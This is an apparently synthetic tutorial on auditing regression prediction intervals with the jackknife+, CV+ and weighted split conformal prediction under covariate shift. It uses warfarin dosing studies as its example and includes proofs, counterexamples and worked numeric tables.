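# Auditing prediction intervals under covariate shift with the weighted jackknife+

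## What an uncertainty audit checks and what covariate shift changes

A prediction interval is a range of values for one input that should contain an unknown outcome with a chosen probability. If a model predicts that a patient needs 5 mg of a drug a day, a 90% prediction interval might run from 3.5 to 6.5 mg. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for putting such intervals around the output of any predictive model. The intervals provably contain the outcome with the chosen probability, however poor the model and whatever the distribution of the data, provided that the new cases are statistically like the old ones. In practice, the new cases often differ. The weighted jackknife+, or JAW, which Prinster, Liu and Saria introduced in *JAWS* (2022), corrects the intervals for one kind of difference, covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer while their relation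 to the outcome stays the same.

Dosing of the blood thinner warfarin is a realistic example. Too little risks a clot, too much risks a bleed, and the right dose varies a lot between patients. In *Machine learning models to predict the warfarin discharge dosage*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) trained four models on records from Asan Medical Center in Seoul to predict a patient's discharge dose from the first two days of the hospital stay. On 634 held-out patients from the same hospital, the models' average error was 0.9 to 1.0 mg, compared with 1.3 mg for the physicians' starting doses. On 891 patients from MIMIC-III, an American intensive-care database, the models' average error rose to between 1.8 and 2.0 mg. The physicians' average error there was 1.8 mg, so the models were no longer more accurate.

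The American patients were only three years older on average than the patients in Seoul, but they also weighed more (87.6 kg against 63.5 kg) and more of them had renal disease (32.8% against 9.6%). Age therefore can't be the whole problem, though it may be part of it. In *Pharmacogenetic-Guided Algorithm to Improve Daily Dose of Warfarin in Elder Han-Chinese Population*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2020) applied an established dosing formula to 544 Chinese patients. The formula came within 20% of the right dose for 61.75% of those under 65 and 51.80% of those over 65.

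All of these are averages over groups. A doctor at the second hospital who sees a predicted dose of 5 mg wants to know, before the patient takes it, how far off that number could be.

### Auditing a finished model

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, use "audit" to mean assessing the reliability of a trained model's individual predictions without changing the model. They argue that the usual check, average error on held-out data, falls short because it offers no assurance once the data shift, and because a low average can hide large errors on particular types of input. Bayesian methods produce uncertainty estimates, but they build them in during training, which doesn't help someone who receives a model that is already trained.

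Resampling uncertainty estimation approximates how much a prediction would have changed if the training sample had been different. It draws random weights for the training points, as if resampling them with replacement. It then uses the gradients and second derivatives of the training loss to estimate the parameters the model would have learned under those weights. The spread of the resulting predictions is the uncertainty score. This score identified large errors better than three alternatives on most of eight benchmark datasets, but on the power-plant output dataset every method performed close to chance. The auditor needs access to the model's internals to compute the score, and no theorem links a given spread to a given probability of error.

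Prinster and colleagues also audit after the fact, but they want the theorem as well. Their example of an auditor is a regulator with limited resources and no detailed knowledge of the model's architecture. This regulator would still need the labelled training data from the company and the ability to rerun the training procedure, because JAW refits the model with training points left out. The company could provide both without explaining how the model works.

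The auditor can then either fix the probability and get back a range, which is called *interval generation*, or fix the range and get back a probability, which is called *error assessment*. Error assessment is useful when a field already has a notion of acceptable error. The cardiovascular physicians advising Choi and colleagues considered an error within 0.5 mg good, within 1.0 mg normal, and within 1.5 mg the least they would accept. With a tolerance of 1.0 mg and a predicted dose of 5 mg, a 90% interval from 3.5 to 6.5 mg extends past the tolerance on both sides, so it can't certify the dose as acceptable at that level. A clinician could act on a guarantee that the error stays within 1 mg with probability at least 75%. Prinster and colleagues make the same point about cancer treatment, where clinicians commonly count a deviation of 5% or 10% from the optimal dose as an error. Error assessment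 works by running the interval method backwards, so the guarantee for intervals has to come first.

### What the guarantee promises

Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the true outcome. The user picks a miscoverage level $\alpha$, the error rate she will put up with, and the method aims for coverage of $1-\alpha$; with $\alpha = 0.1$ the target is 90%. For $n$ training points $(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_n,Y_n)$ and a test point with known input $X_{n+1}$ and unknown outcome $Y_{n+1}$, the promise reads

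$$P\{Y_{n+1} \in \hat{C}(X_{n+1})\} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

This probability, called *marginal coverage*, is over all the randomness in both the training data and the test point. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes it as an average over many repeated experiments. This average can hide poor coverage in a subgroup. Suppose that 80% of a hospital's patients are under 70 and 20% are older, and that the intervals contain the right dose for 95% of the younger patients but only 70% of the older ones. Marginal coverage is then $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90$, so the intervals exactly meet their 90% target even though they miss the right dose for 30% of the older patients.

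The standard proofs need the $n+1$ data points to be *exchangeable*, which means that their joint distribution is the same in any order. In a shuffled stack of patient files, for example, the last file is no more likely to be unusual than the first. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but independence isn't required. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the example of a pair of binary values that is (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. If the first value is 0, the second is three times as likely to be 1 as 0, so the values are dependent, but swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution. A hundred patients from Seoul followed by one from an American intensive-care unit are not exchangeable, because the patient from the different population always comes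 last.

### Covariate shift, and the shift that isn't one

Covariate shift is one way exchangeability can fail. The training points come independently from $P_X \times P_{Y|X}$, and the test point comes from $\tilde{P}_X \times P_{Y|X}$. The input distribution changes from $P_X$ to $\tilde{P}_X$, but the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same. In the standard version, $\tilde{P}_X$ is fixed independently of the training data.

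Suppose the intervals from the last example are used at a second hospital, where half of the patients are over 70. If patients of a given age respond to the drug in the same way at both hospitals, coverage within each age group stays the same. Overall coverage falls from the nominal 90% to $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.825$, or 82.5%, only because the mix of ages has changed.

The quantity that describes this change is the likelihood ratio, or weight,

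$$w(x) = \frac{d\tilde{P}_X(x)}{dP_X(x)},$$

which is how much more common input $x$ is in the test distribution than in the training distribution. For the older patients it is $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ and for the younger ones $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. An error that the model made on an older patient in the training data therefore carries four times the weight of an error on a younger one when the question is about the second hospital. The ratio has to exist, which rules out test inputs that could never have occurred in training. If the first hospital admits nobody over 80, no weighting of its records will say anything about patients of 85.

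The other kind of change is in $P_{Y|X}$ itself, which warfarin also illustrates. The models of Choi and colleagues use 17 clinical variables and no genetic data, but genes affect the dose. Among the older patients Ren and colleagues studied, those with the usual form of the gene *CYP2C9* needed 3.16 mg a day on average, and carriers of a variant needed 2.39 mg. For a second gene, *VKORC1*, they cite earlier work in which about 90% of Chinese people but only 20% of Caucasians carried a variant that lowers the dose. So patients with the same values for all 17 variables may well need different doses, on average, in Seoul and in the United States. Giving more weight to the heavier or older Koreans does not correct for this difference.

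If genotype had been one of the model's inputs, the same biological difference would have appeared as a difference in inputs and counted as covariate shift. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on both the two populations and which variables someone chose to record.

The outcome variable can drift as well. Choi and colleagues treated the discharge dose as correct, assuming that patients had reached their target clotting level by then. The last clotting measurement averaged 2.2 in both groups, but it varied more among the American patients (a standard deviation of 0.8 against 0.5), who also had shorter stays (8.2 days against 14.4). Some of their discharge doses may not have settled yet. The physicians' error also rose, from 1.3 to 1.8 mg, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The models' error doubled, probably because of both covariate shift and drift in the outcome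 variable, but we can't tell from the published averages how much each contributed.

### Split conformal prediction and the rank argument

The simplest conformal method shows where the $1-\alpha$ comes from. Split conformal prediction goes as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts and fit the model $\hat\mu$ on the first.
2. For each of the $m$ points in the second part, the calibration set, compute the absolute error $|Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)|$.
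3. Sort these errors and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil$.
4. For a new input, return the interval $\hat\mu(X_{n+1}) \pm \hat q$.

The errors have to come from points the model was not trained on, because a model usually overfits its training points, which makes its errors on them too small.

With $m = 19$ calibration patients and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k = \lceil 0.9 \times 20 \rceil = 18$. If the new patient's true dose were known, we could compute her error as well, making 20 errors. If the 20 patients are exchangeable, so are their errors, because the model was fixed before any of their data were seen. Without ties, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability $18/20 = 0.9$. Ties can only raise this probability. Her error is among the 18 smallest of all 20 exactly when it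 is no larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19, which is exactly when the interval covers her dose. In general, the probability of coverage is at least $k/(m+1)$, and $k$ is chosen to make this at least $1-\alpha$.

The argument does not depend on the accuracy of $\hat\mu$. A bad model has large calibration errors, so its intervals are wide and not very useful, but they still cover at the promised rate. The argument also works for small $m$, although the interval becomes infinite if $m$ is too small. With eight calibration points and $\alpha = 0.1$, the method requires the ninth smallest error, but there are only eight, so the interval must be the whole real line to guarantee coverage.

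The 90% guarantee depends entirely on the new error being equally likely to take any rank. If the model makes larger errors on older patients and the new patient comes from a hospital with more of them, her error tends to be one of the larger ones, and it falls among the 18 smallest less than 90% of the time.

### Full conformal prediction, and what each method costs

Split conformal prediction needs one model fit, but the points used for calibration can't help to train the model. An even split of the 2,534 training patients in Seoul would leave 1,267 for fitting, and a model fitted to fewer patients will tend to have larger errors and so wider intervals. An auditor who has a finished model and fresh labelled cases from the original population avoids this loss of training data, but often no such cases exist and all the labels have already gone into training.

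Full conformal prediction uses every point for both purposes. The difficulty is that the errors on the training points and the error on the test point are comparable only if the model has treated them alike, and the test point's outcome is unknown. The method gets round this by trying every outcome in turn. For a candidate value $y$:

1. Add the point $(X_{n+1}, y)$ to the $n$ training points and fit the model to all $n+1$.
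2. Compute the absolute error of this model on each of the $n+1$ points.
3. Keep $y$ if the error on the added point is no larger than the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of the other $n$ errors.

The prediction set consists of the values of $y$ that pass the test. Almost all the fits use a made-up outcome, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that these fits are irrelevant to coverage. The set covers the truth exactly when the true value $Y_{n+1}$ passes, and in the fit that tests this value, the added point is real. As long as the training procedure ignores the order of the data, its $n+1$ errors are exchangeable and the rank argument applies as before.

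Full conformal prediction takes a lot of computation because it refits the model for every candidate outcome. A continuous outcome has infinitely many candidates, so in practice one tries a grid. For warfarin doses from 0.5 to 10 mg in steps of 0.1, that is 96 fits for each patient, or 85,536 for the 891 patients in the American sample. Shortcuts exist for some models, such as linear regression, but not for a typical neural network. Prinster and colleagues start from the jackknife+ as a compromise between full and split conformal prediction. It refits the model once per training point and holds no data back, but its guarantee is somewhat weaker.

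### Deducing coverage and counting it

Neither procedure uses labelled cases from the second hospital, so an auditor who reports 90% coverage there is relying on a deduction. Coverage is at least 90% if the data are exchangeable, or if they differ by covariate shift alone and the method has corrected for it with the right weights. The deduction is valid, but its conclusion is only as reliable as these premises. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber et al., 2022) states that weighted conformal prediction requires covariate shift to hold and the likelihood ratio to be known exactly or well approximated.

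The second premise is easier to work on. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratio from unlabelled test inputs, which a hospital has as soon as patients arrive, and still got correct coverage in a low-dimensional example. But unlabelled inputs carry no information about whether $P_{Y|X}$ has changed, so patients' ages and weights alone cannot show whether patients in the new place respond differently to the drug.

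With labelled test data, an auditor can count how many true outcomes fall inside their intervals. If the intervals cover 90% of a hospital's patients, the share covered in a sample of 200 will be between roughly 86% and 94% about 95% of the time, so a result of 80% would be hard to attribute to chance. Choi and colleagues used such labels to discover that the models' error had doubled. Only seven of the 14 studies in the systematic review *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* tested their models on outside data.

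## From the jackknife to the jackknife+

An auditor who has no labelled cases from the second hospital, and none to hold out from the first, must estimate a model's errors from the patients it was trained on. The quickest way is to take the 90th percentile of the training residuals $|Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)|$ and extend each new prediction by that amount in both directions. Because of overfitting, the resulting intervals usually cover fewer than 90% of new patients. In an extreme case, the model predicts a patient's dose by copying that of the most similar training patient. Each training patient is most similar to herself, so all the training residuals are zero and the intervals have no width.

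### The jackknife

Statisticians have long dealt with this problem by leaving data out. Maurice Quenouille, in papers of 1949 and 1956, and John Tukey, in 1958, recomputed estimates on parts of a sample to judge their bias and accuracy. Rupert Miller reviewed the technique, by then known as the jackknife, in 1974. In the same year Mervyn Stone used leave-one-out fits to assess predictions, under the name of cross-validation. For a prediction interval, the jackknife goes as follows:

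1. For each training point $i$, fit a model $\hat\mu_{-i}$ to the other $n-1$ points and compute the leave-one-out residual $R_i = |Y_i - \hat\mu_{-i}(X_i)|$.
2. Fit the model $\hat\mu$ to all $n$ points.
3. Return $\hat\mu(X_{n+1}) \pm \hat q$, where $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $R_i$ and $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$.

Each $R_i$ is an error on a point left out of the model's fit, and a model fitted to 2,533 patients should be about as accurate as one fitted to 2,534. So the jackknife tends to cover at about the right rate. But Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) show in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* that this can't be guaranteed for every fitting algorithm.

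In their counterexample the outcome is always 0. The fitted model predicts 0 for inputs in its training set and the number of training points for every other input. With nine training points, each leave-one-out model is trained on eight, so it predicts 8 for the missing point, and all nine residuals are 8. The full model predicts 9 for a new input, so the jackknife interval is $9 \pm 8$, or [1, 17], which never contains the true outcome. More data doesn't help, because with $n$ points the interval is $n \pm (n-1)$, which always starts at 1.

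Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, explain the failure by noting that the full model is trained on one more observation than each leave-one-out model, so its error on the new point is not quite comparable with the leave-one-out residuals. Adding one patient normally makes a model slightly better, if it makes any difference, but a guarantee for all algorithms must also hold for those whose models get worse.

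Angelopoulos and colleagues give an even simpler counterexample, in which the model predicts 0 for every input when the number of training points is even and 1 when it is odd. If the outcome is again always 0 and there are nine training points, the leave-one-out models make no errors. The full model predicts 1, so the jackknife interval is the single value 1.

### The jackknife+

Barber and colleagues remove the mismatch by leaving the full model out of the calculation. Each leave-one-out model also predicts the new outcome, which gives $n$ separate intervals $\hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1}) \pm R_i$, and the jackknife+ picks its endpoints from theirs. Write $\hat q^{+}\{v_i\}$ for the $k$-th smallest of $v_1,\dots,v_n$, with the same $k$ as before (and infinity if $k$ exceeds $n$). The jackknife+ interval is

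$$\hat C(X_{n+1}) = \Big[ -\hat q^{+}\big\{-(\hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1}) - R_i)\big\},\ \ \hat q^{+}\big\{\hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1}) + R_i\big\} \Big].$$

The lower endpoint mirrors the upper one and is the $k$-th largest of the $n$ lower ends. Angelopoulos and colleagues write it as the negative of the $k$-th smallest negated lower end, because the ordinary $\alpha$ quantile of the lower ends is not always the same value.

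Suppose that there are nine training points, that $\alpha = 0.2$, and that the full model predicts 10.0 for the new input. The leave-one-out fits give these numbers:

| Left-out point | Prediction for the new input | Residual | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
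| 5 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 11.3 |

Here $k = \lceil 0.8 \times 10 \rceil = 8$. The eighth smallest residual is 2.0, so the jackknife interval is [8.0, 12.0]. For the jackknife+, the eighth smallest upper end is 12.2 and the eighth largest lower end is 8.2, so the interval is [8.2, 12.2]. Both ends come from point 4. The interval is as wide as the jackknife's but 0.2 higher, because the model fitted without point 4 predicts 10.2 instead of 10.0.

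The jackknife+ interval contains the true outcome in both counterexamples. In the first, the leave-one-out models predict 8 for the new input and have residuals of 8, so the interval is [0, 16], which just includes the true outcome. In the second, the interval is the single value 0, which is the true outcome.

But the full model in the second example predicts 1, which lies outside the jackknife+ interval. For $\alpha \le 0.5$ the interval always contains the median of the leave-one-out predictions (10.0 in the nine-point data), but it need not contain the full model's prediction. In an audit of a finished model, the interval is therefore a likely range for the outcome, and not strictly a margin of error around the prediction that the clinician sees. A prediction outside the interval probably depends heavily on individual training points.

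### Why coverage is at least 1 − 2α

If the $n+1$ data points are exchangeable and the fitting algorithm ignores their order, the jackknife+ satisfies

$$P\{Y_{n+1} \in \hat C(X_{n+1})\} \ge 1 - 2\alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, this guarantees 80% coverage, not 90%. The guarantee also applies to algorithms that use randomness, such as those that shuffle the data before training, as long as reordering the data does not change the distribution of their output.

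The proof treats the new patient's outcome as known, which gives $n+1$ labelled points. For every pair of points $i$ and $j$, it considers a model fitted to the other $n-1$ points. Because this model has seen neither $i$ nor $j$, its errors on them can be compared fairly. Point $i$ beats $j$ if the model's error on $i$ is strictly larger, so the winner is the point that is harder to predict. These comparisons form a tournament. The jackknife+ only requires fitting the models that leave out the new point and one training point $i$, which are the leave-one-out models $\hat\mu_{-i}$.

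Call a point *strange* if it wins at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of its $n$ games.

**If the interval misses, the new point is strange.** Suppose $Y_{n+1}$ lies above the upper endpoint. Then it lies above $\hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1}) + R_i$ for at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of the training points $i$. For each of these, the error of $\hat\mu_{-i}$ on the new point exceeds its error $R_i$ on point $i$, so the new point beats $i$. The same argument applies if $Y_{n+1}$ lies below the lower endpoint.

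**There can't be many strange points.** A strange point fails to win at most $n - (1-\alpha)(n+1) = \alpha(n+1) - 1$ games. If there are $s$ strange points, they play $s(s-1)/2$ games among themselves, and in every game at least one of the two fails to win. Therefore

$$\frac{s(s-1)}{2} \le s\,\big(\alpha(n+1) - 1\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \le 2\alpha(n+1) - 1 .$$

The data are exchangeable and the algorithm's output doesn't depend on their order, so the new point is as likely to be strange as any training point. This probability is the expected value of $s$ divided by $n+1$, which is less than $2\alpha$. The probability of a miss is no larger, so it is also less than $2\alpha$.

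In the nine-point example, a strange point must win at least eight of its nine games, and at most $2 \times 0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 3$ of the ten points can do so. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 30%, compared with the theorem's bound of 40%. The two bounds differ by $1/(n+1)$, which is negligible in large samples.

Barber and colleagues also give a version for skewed outcomes, which uses signed residuals and separate error rates for the two ends of the interval. If the two rates add up to $\alpha$, the guarantee is again $1-2\alpha$.

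### Why the factor of 2 stays

In split conformal prediction, a single model produces all the errors, so they form one ranking. Among ten ranked points, only the top two can beat at least eight others. In the jackknife+ tournament, each pair of points has its own model, so the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of these three also beats the other seven points, each has eight wins, and three points are strange instead of two.

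Angelopoulos and colleagues extend this pattern to any size with a group of $2\alpha(n+1) - 1$ points, each of which beats half of the others in the group and every point outside it. With 1,000 points and $\alpha = 0.1$, there are 199 strange points, whereas a ranking would allow only 100. So the counting step in the proof cannot be improved.

This leaves open whether real data and a real algorithm could produce such a tournament. Barber and colleagues construct an example with points drawn independently from one distribution. Just under a fraction $2\alpha$ of the points are "bad", with outcome $\tau$, and the rest are "good", with outcome 0. The model always predicts the good points correctly. Each point also has a random sign and a random number $C$ between −1 and 1. For a bad point, the model predicts $\tau C$ times the product of the signs of all the model's training points.

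Leaving out one training point removes its sign from the product, so the product is +1 for about half of the leave-one-out models and −1 for the rest. A bad new point has an error of $\tau(1-C)$ when the product is +1, which is larger than the errors of a share $(1-C)/2$ of the bad training points. When the product is −1, its error is $\tau(1+C)$ and the share is $(1+C)/2$. The two shares average one half whatever the value of $C$. The new point's error is also larger than those of all the good points, so it has the larger error in about $(1-2\alpha) + \alpha = 1-\alpha$ of its comparisons. Nearly every bad point is therefore strange and falls outside the interval.

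Coverage in this example is at most $1 - 2\alpha + 6\sqrt{\log n / n}$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound falls below 90% only when $n$ is above about 38,000, though Barber and colleagues say a more careful construction would improve the constant 6. The example rules out a guarantee of $1-\alpha$ coverage for all algorithms and sample sizes. But it gives little reason to expect coverage of 80% in practice, because removing a single training point can change all of its model's predictions for bad points.

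An auditor who needs a coverage guarantee can still get one by setting $\alpha$ to half the error rate she will tolerate. To guarantee 80% coverage on the nine-point data, she sets $\alpha = 0.1$. Then $k = 9$, and the interval widens from [8.2, 12.2] to [7.3, 13.3].

### The minmax version

The jackknife-minmax also guarantees the full $1-\alpha$. It adds the jackknife's margin $\hat q$ to the largest leave-one-out prediction and subtracts it from the smallest:

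$$\Big[ \min_i \hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1}) - \hat q,\ \ \max_i \hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1}) + \hat q \Big].$$

For the nine points at $\alpha = 0.2$ this is $[9.8 - 2.0,\ 10.3 + 2.0] = [7.8, 12.3]$.

In the proof, point $i$ now beats $j$ only if its smallest error, over all the models that leave out $i$ and one other point, is larger than the error on $j$ of the model trained without $i$ and $j$. The strange point whose smallest error is lowest can't beat any other strange point, because their errors are all at least as large as its smallest error. Its wins, which number at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, must therefore all be against points that are not strange. That leaves at most $\alpha(n+1)$ strange points, without the factor of 2.

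On the nine-point data, the minmax interval guarantees 80% coverage with a width of 4.5, compared with 6.0 from halving $\alpha$. But its width depends on the smallest and largest of the $n$ leave-one-out predictions, so one unusual model can widen it. At the same $\alpha$, it always contains the jackknife+ interval, and in experiments by Barber and colleagues it generally covered more often than required.

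### CV+ and the cost of refitting

The jackknife+ requires 2,534 model fits, one for each training patient in Seoul. Full conformal prediction required 85,536 fits for the 891 American patients, and each new patient adds more. The jackknife+ can reuse its models for new patients, but it requires a prediction from every model for every patient, or about 2.3 million predictions for the American sample.

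CV+ reduces both numbers. It divides the training data into $K$ folds of equal size and fits one model without each fold. The model that left out a point's fold is used to compute both that point's residual and the matching prediction at the new input. The formula for the endpoints stays the same. Ten folds require ten fits, and setting $K = n$ gives the jackknife+. With ten folds, each model is trained on only 90% of the data, so the residuals tend to be a little larger and the intervals a little wider.

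For independent draws from one distribution, CV+ covers with probability at least

$$1 - 2\alpha - \min\left\{ \frac{2(K-1)}{n+K},\ \frac{n-K}{n(K+1)} \right\} .$$

The minimum is the reduction in guaranteed coverage compared with the jackknife+, and it never exceeds $\sqrt{2/n}$. With 2,530 patients in ten folds of 253 and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 0.7 percentage points, so the guarantee is 79.3% instead of 80%.

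The first term in the minimum is smaller when there are few folds, and it comes from work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. Within each fold, the share of points with errors at least as large as the new patient's becomes a p-value after a small correction, meaning that it falls below any level $t$ with probability at most $t$. The average of several p-values falls below $t$ with probability at most $2t$, so a quite different argument gives the same factor of 2. The second term comes from the tournament argument, with games only between points in different folds.

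Vovk had already proposed a closely related method, cross-conformal prediction, in 2015. It keeps every candidate outcome that would not win too many games, and this set always lies inside the CV+ interval. The two are identical in the nine-point example with $K = n$. In general, the set can consist of separate pieces, whereas CV+ always gives a single interval. The tournament proof also applies to cross-conformal prediction and gave the leave-one-out version its first meaningful guarantee.

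### Stability brings coverage close to the target

The counterexamples all use models that change drastically when one training point is removed. Barber and colleagues call an algorithm *out-of-sample stable*, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$, if for each training point $i$

$$P\{ |\hat\mu(X_{n+1}) - \hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1})| \le \varepsilon \} \ge 1 - \nu .$$

If the data are independent draws from one distribution and the algorithm is stable, the jackknife interval, widened by $\varepsilon$ on each side, contains the outcome with probability at least $1 - \alpha - 2\sqrt{\nu}$. For the jackknife+ interval, widened by $2\varepsilon$ on each side, the bound is $1 - \alpha - 4\sqrt{\nu}$. If no narrow range of outcomes is very likely for a given input, the widening can be left out with only a small loss of coverage.

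The proof of the jackknife result hypothetically adds the new point to the training set of each leave-one-out model, so that every model has $n$ training points, like the full model. The errors of these models on the points they leave out are exchangeable with the full model's error on the new point, so the rank argument from split conformal prediction applies. The auditor can't compute these errors because the new outcome is unknown. But stability implies that, on average, at most a share $\nu$ of them differ from the actual residuals by more than $\varepsilon$. By Markov's inequality, this share exceeds $\sqrt\nu$ with probability at most $\sqrt\nu$. Allowing for a share $\sqrt\nu$ of the residuals to be off by more than $\varepsilon$ lowers the coverage guarantee by another $\sqrt\nu$.

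Stability is easy to establish for nearest-neighbour regression. If a model averages the outcomes of the $K$ most similar training patients, removing one patient changes a prediction only if that patient was among the $K$, which has probability $K/n$. So the algorithm is stable with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\nu = K/n$, whatever the distribution of the data. With five neighbours, 2,534 patients and $\alpha = 0.1$, the jackknife is guaranteed to cover about 81%. The corresponding bound for the jackknife+ is about 72%, and it exceeds the 80% guaranteed without any stability assumption only above 8,000 patients. The jackknife+ bound is lower because its proof relies on a comparison with the jackknife, not because of any known weakness in the method. These theorems explain why coverage approaches $1-\alpha$ in large samples, but they don't guarantee that it is close to $1-\alpha$ for a hospital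 with a few thousand records.

The naive interval from the start of this section needs *in-sample* stability, meaning that the prediction for a training patient hardly changes when she is removed from the training data. Stability at a new input is not enough. Nearest-neighbour methods lack in-sample stability because every training patient is her own nearest neighbour. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, has both kinds of stability. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses knowledge of a model's stability to fit the model only once. It enlarges the training residuals by bounds on how much they could change, which keeps the coverage guarantee if the bounds are valid.

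### Where the jackknife breaks down

Barber and colleagues tested the methods in simulations, using an algorithm that is stable in some settings but not others. Each run had 100 test points and 100 training points with $d$ input variables, where $d$ ranged from 5 to 200. The outcome was a linear function of the inputs plus noise. They fitted the model by ordinary least squares, choosing the solution with the smallest coefficients when several fitted equally well. The target coverage was 90%, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

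When $d$ was well below 100, the jackknife and the jackknife+ both covered about 90%, with nearly identical widths. At $d = 100$, there are as many coefficients as data points, which makes least squares very unstable. The jackknife's coverage fell to about 50% there and was still well below the target when $d$ was slightly above 100. The jackknife+ stayed at about 90% throughout, with intervals only slightly wider than the jackknife's. The two methods gave similar results again when $d$ was much larger than 100, because the smallest-coefficient solution becomes stable.

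The naive interval had zero coverage from $d = 100$ on, because the model then fits the training data perfectly. Split conformal prediction was the only other method to stay at about 90% for every $d$. Its intervals were widest near $d = 50$, because it fitted the model to only half of the data.

Barber and colleagues also compared the methods on three real datasets, covering crime rates in communities, comments on blog posts and use of medical care. They fitted ridge regression, random forests and neural networks, using 200 training points each time. The jackknife and the jackknife+ both covered very close to 90%. The jackknife+ had slightly higher coverage and slightly wider intervals when the algorithm was less stable. So the jackknife usually works, but with the jackknife+ an auditor does not have to know whether her case is an exception.

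The jackknife's guarantee requires the algorithm to be stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that nobody has proved stability for most modern algorithms, and that in general no empirical test can certify it. A regulator who doesn't know how the model works therefore can't use the guarantee, because she can't check whether the algorithm is stable.

The one broad exception is bagging, which averages models fitted to random resamples of the data and, according to a 2024 result by Soloff and colleagues, makes any algorithm stable without further assumptions. With bagged ensembles, the jackknife+ also takes little computation. Kim and colleagues obtain each leave-one-out model by averaging only the ensemble members whose resamples omit the left-out point, so no extra fits are needed. Their coverage guarantee is again $1-2\alpha$, provided that the number of resamples is drawn at random from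 a suitable binomial distribution.

Stability does not make up for a lack of exchangeability. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) applied the jackknife to simulated time series in which each value shares a random component with the next. The model averaged the two nearest neighbours, which is a very stable method on independent data. With 200 training points, coverage fell far below the 90% target when the series had many dimensions. When a point in the middle of a series is left out, its successors stay in the training set, but the test point has no successors there. Also leaving out a window of points after each left-out point brought coverage back to near 90%, with smaller prediction regions than split conformal prediction.

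Covariate shift breaks exchangeability, but this affects only one step of the jackknife+ proof. The limit on the number of strange points holds for any data, and a miss still means that the new point is strange. But under covariate shift, the new point may be more likely to be strange than a typical training point, and then the $2\alpha$ bound no longer follows.

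## Reweighting conformal prediction for shifted inputs

Covariate shift also breaks the rank argument behind split conformal prediction, because the new patient's error is no longer equally likely to take any rank. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas keep the rest of the argument but replace the equal probabilities with unequal ones, which can be calculated if the likelihood ratio $w(x)$ is known.

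### Weighted split conformal prediction

Suppose that the model is already fitted and that $n$ calibration patients have errors $R_1,\dots,R_n$. For a new patient with input $x$, the normalised weights are

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1}(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)} .$$

The first formula applies to the calibration patients and the second to the new patient, and the $n+1$ weights add up to 1. The new patient's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. It then adds up the normalised weights of the calibration errors, from the smallest error upwards, until the total reaches $1-\alpha$. The error at that point is the margin $\hat q(x)$, and the interval is $\hat\mu(x) \pm \hat q(x)$. If the total never reaches $1-\alpha$, the interval is the whole real line. When the weights are equal, each is $1/(n+1)$ and the margin is the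 same as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

Take the two hospitals from before, where patients over 70 have a weight of 2.5 and younger patients a weight of 0.625. Only the ratio of the two matters in the formulas, so we can use 4 and 1. Suppose the first hospital provides 19 calibration patients, 15 of them younger and 4 older, with these errors:

| Error (mg) | Patients | Weight | Running total |
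|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | 14 younger, 1 older | 18 | 18 |
| 1.8 | 1 older | 4 | 22 |
| 2.0 | 1 younger | 1 | 23 |
| 2.4 | 1 older | 4 | 27 |
| 3.0 | 1 older | 4 | 31 |

With $\alpha = 0.2$, ordinary split conformal prediction uses the 16th smallest error, 1.8 mg, as the margin. For a younger patient at the second hospital, the total weight is $31 + 1 = 32$, and 80% of that is 25.6. The running total of the weights passes 25.6 at an error of 2.4 mg, so the margin is 2.4 mg. For an older patient, the total weight is 35 and the threshold is 28, so the margin is 3.0 mg.

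Both margins are wider than 1.8 mg because the older patients, whose errors are mostly large, now get more weight. The older patient's margin is wider only because her own weight, which the method places at infinity, is larger. The method does not estimate how hard her dose is to predict, and the 80% still applies to the second hospital's patients as a whole.

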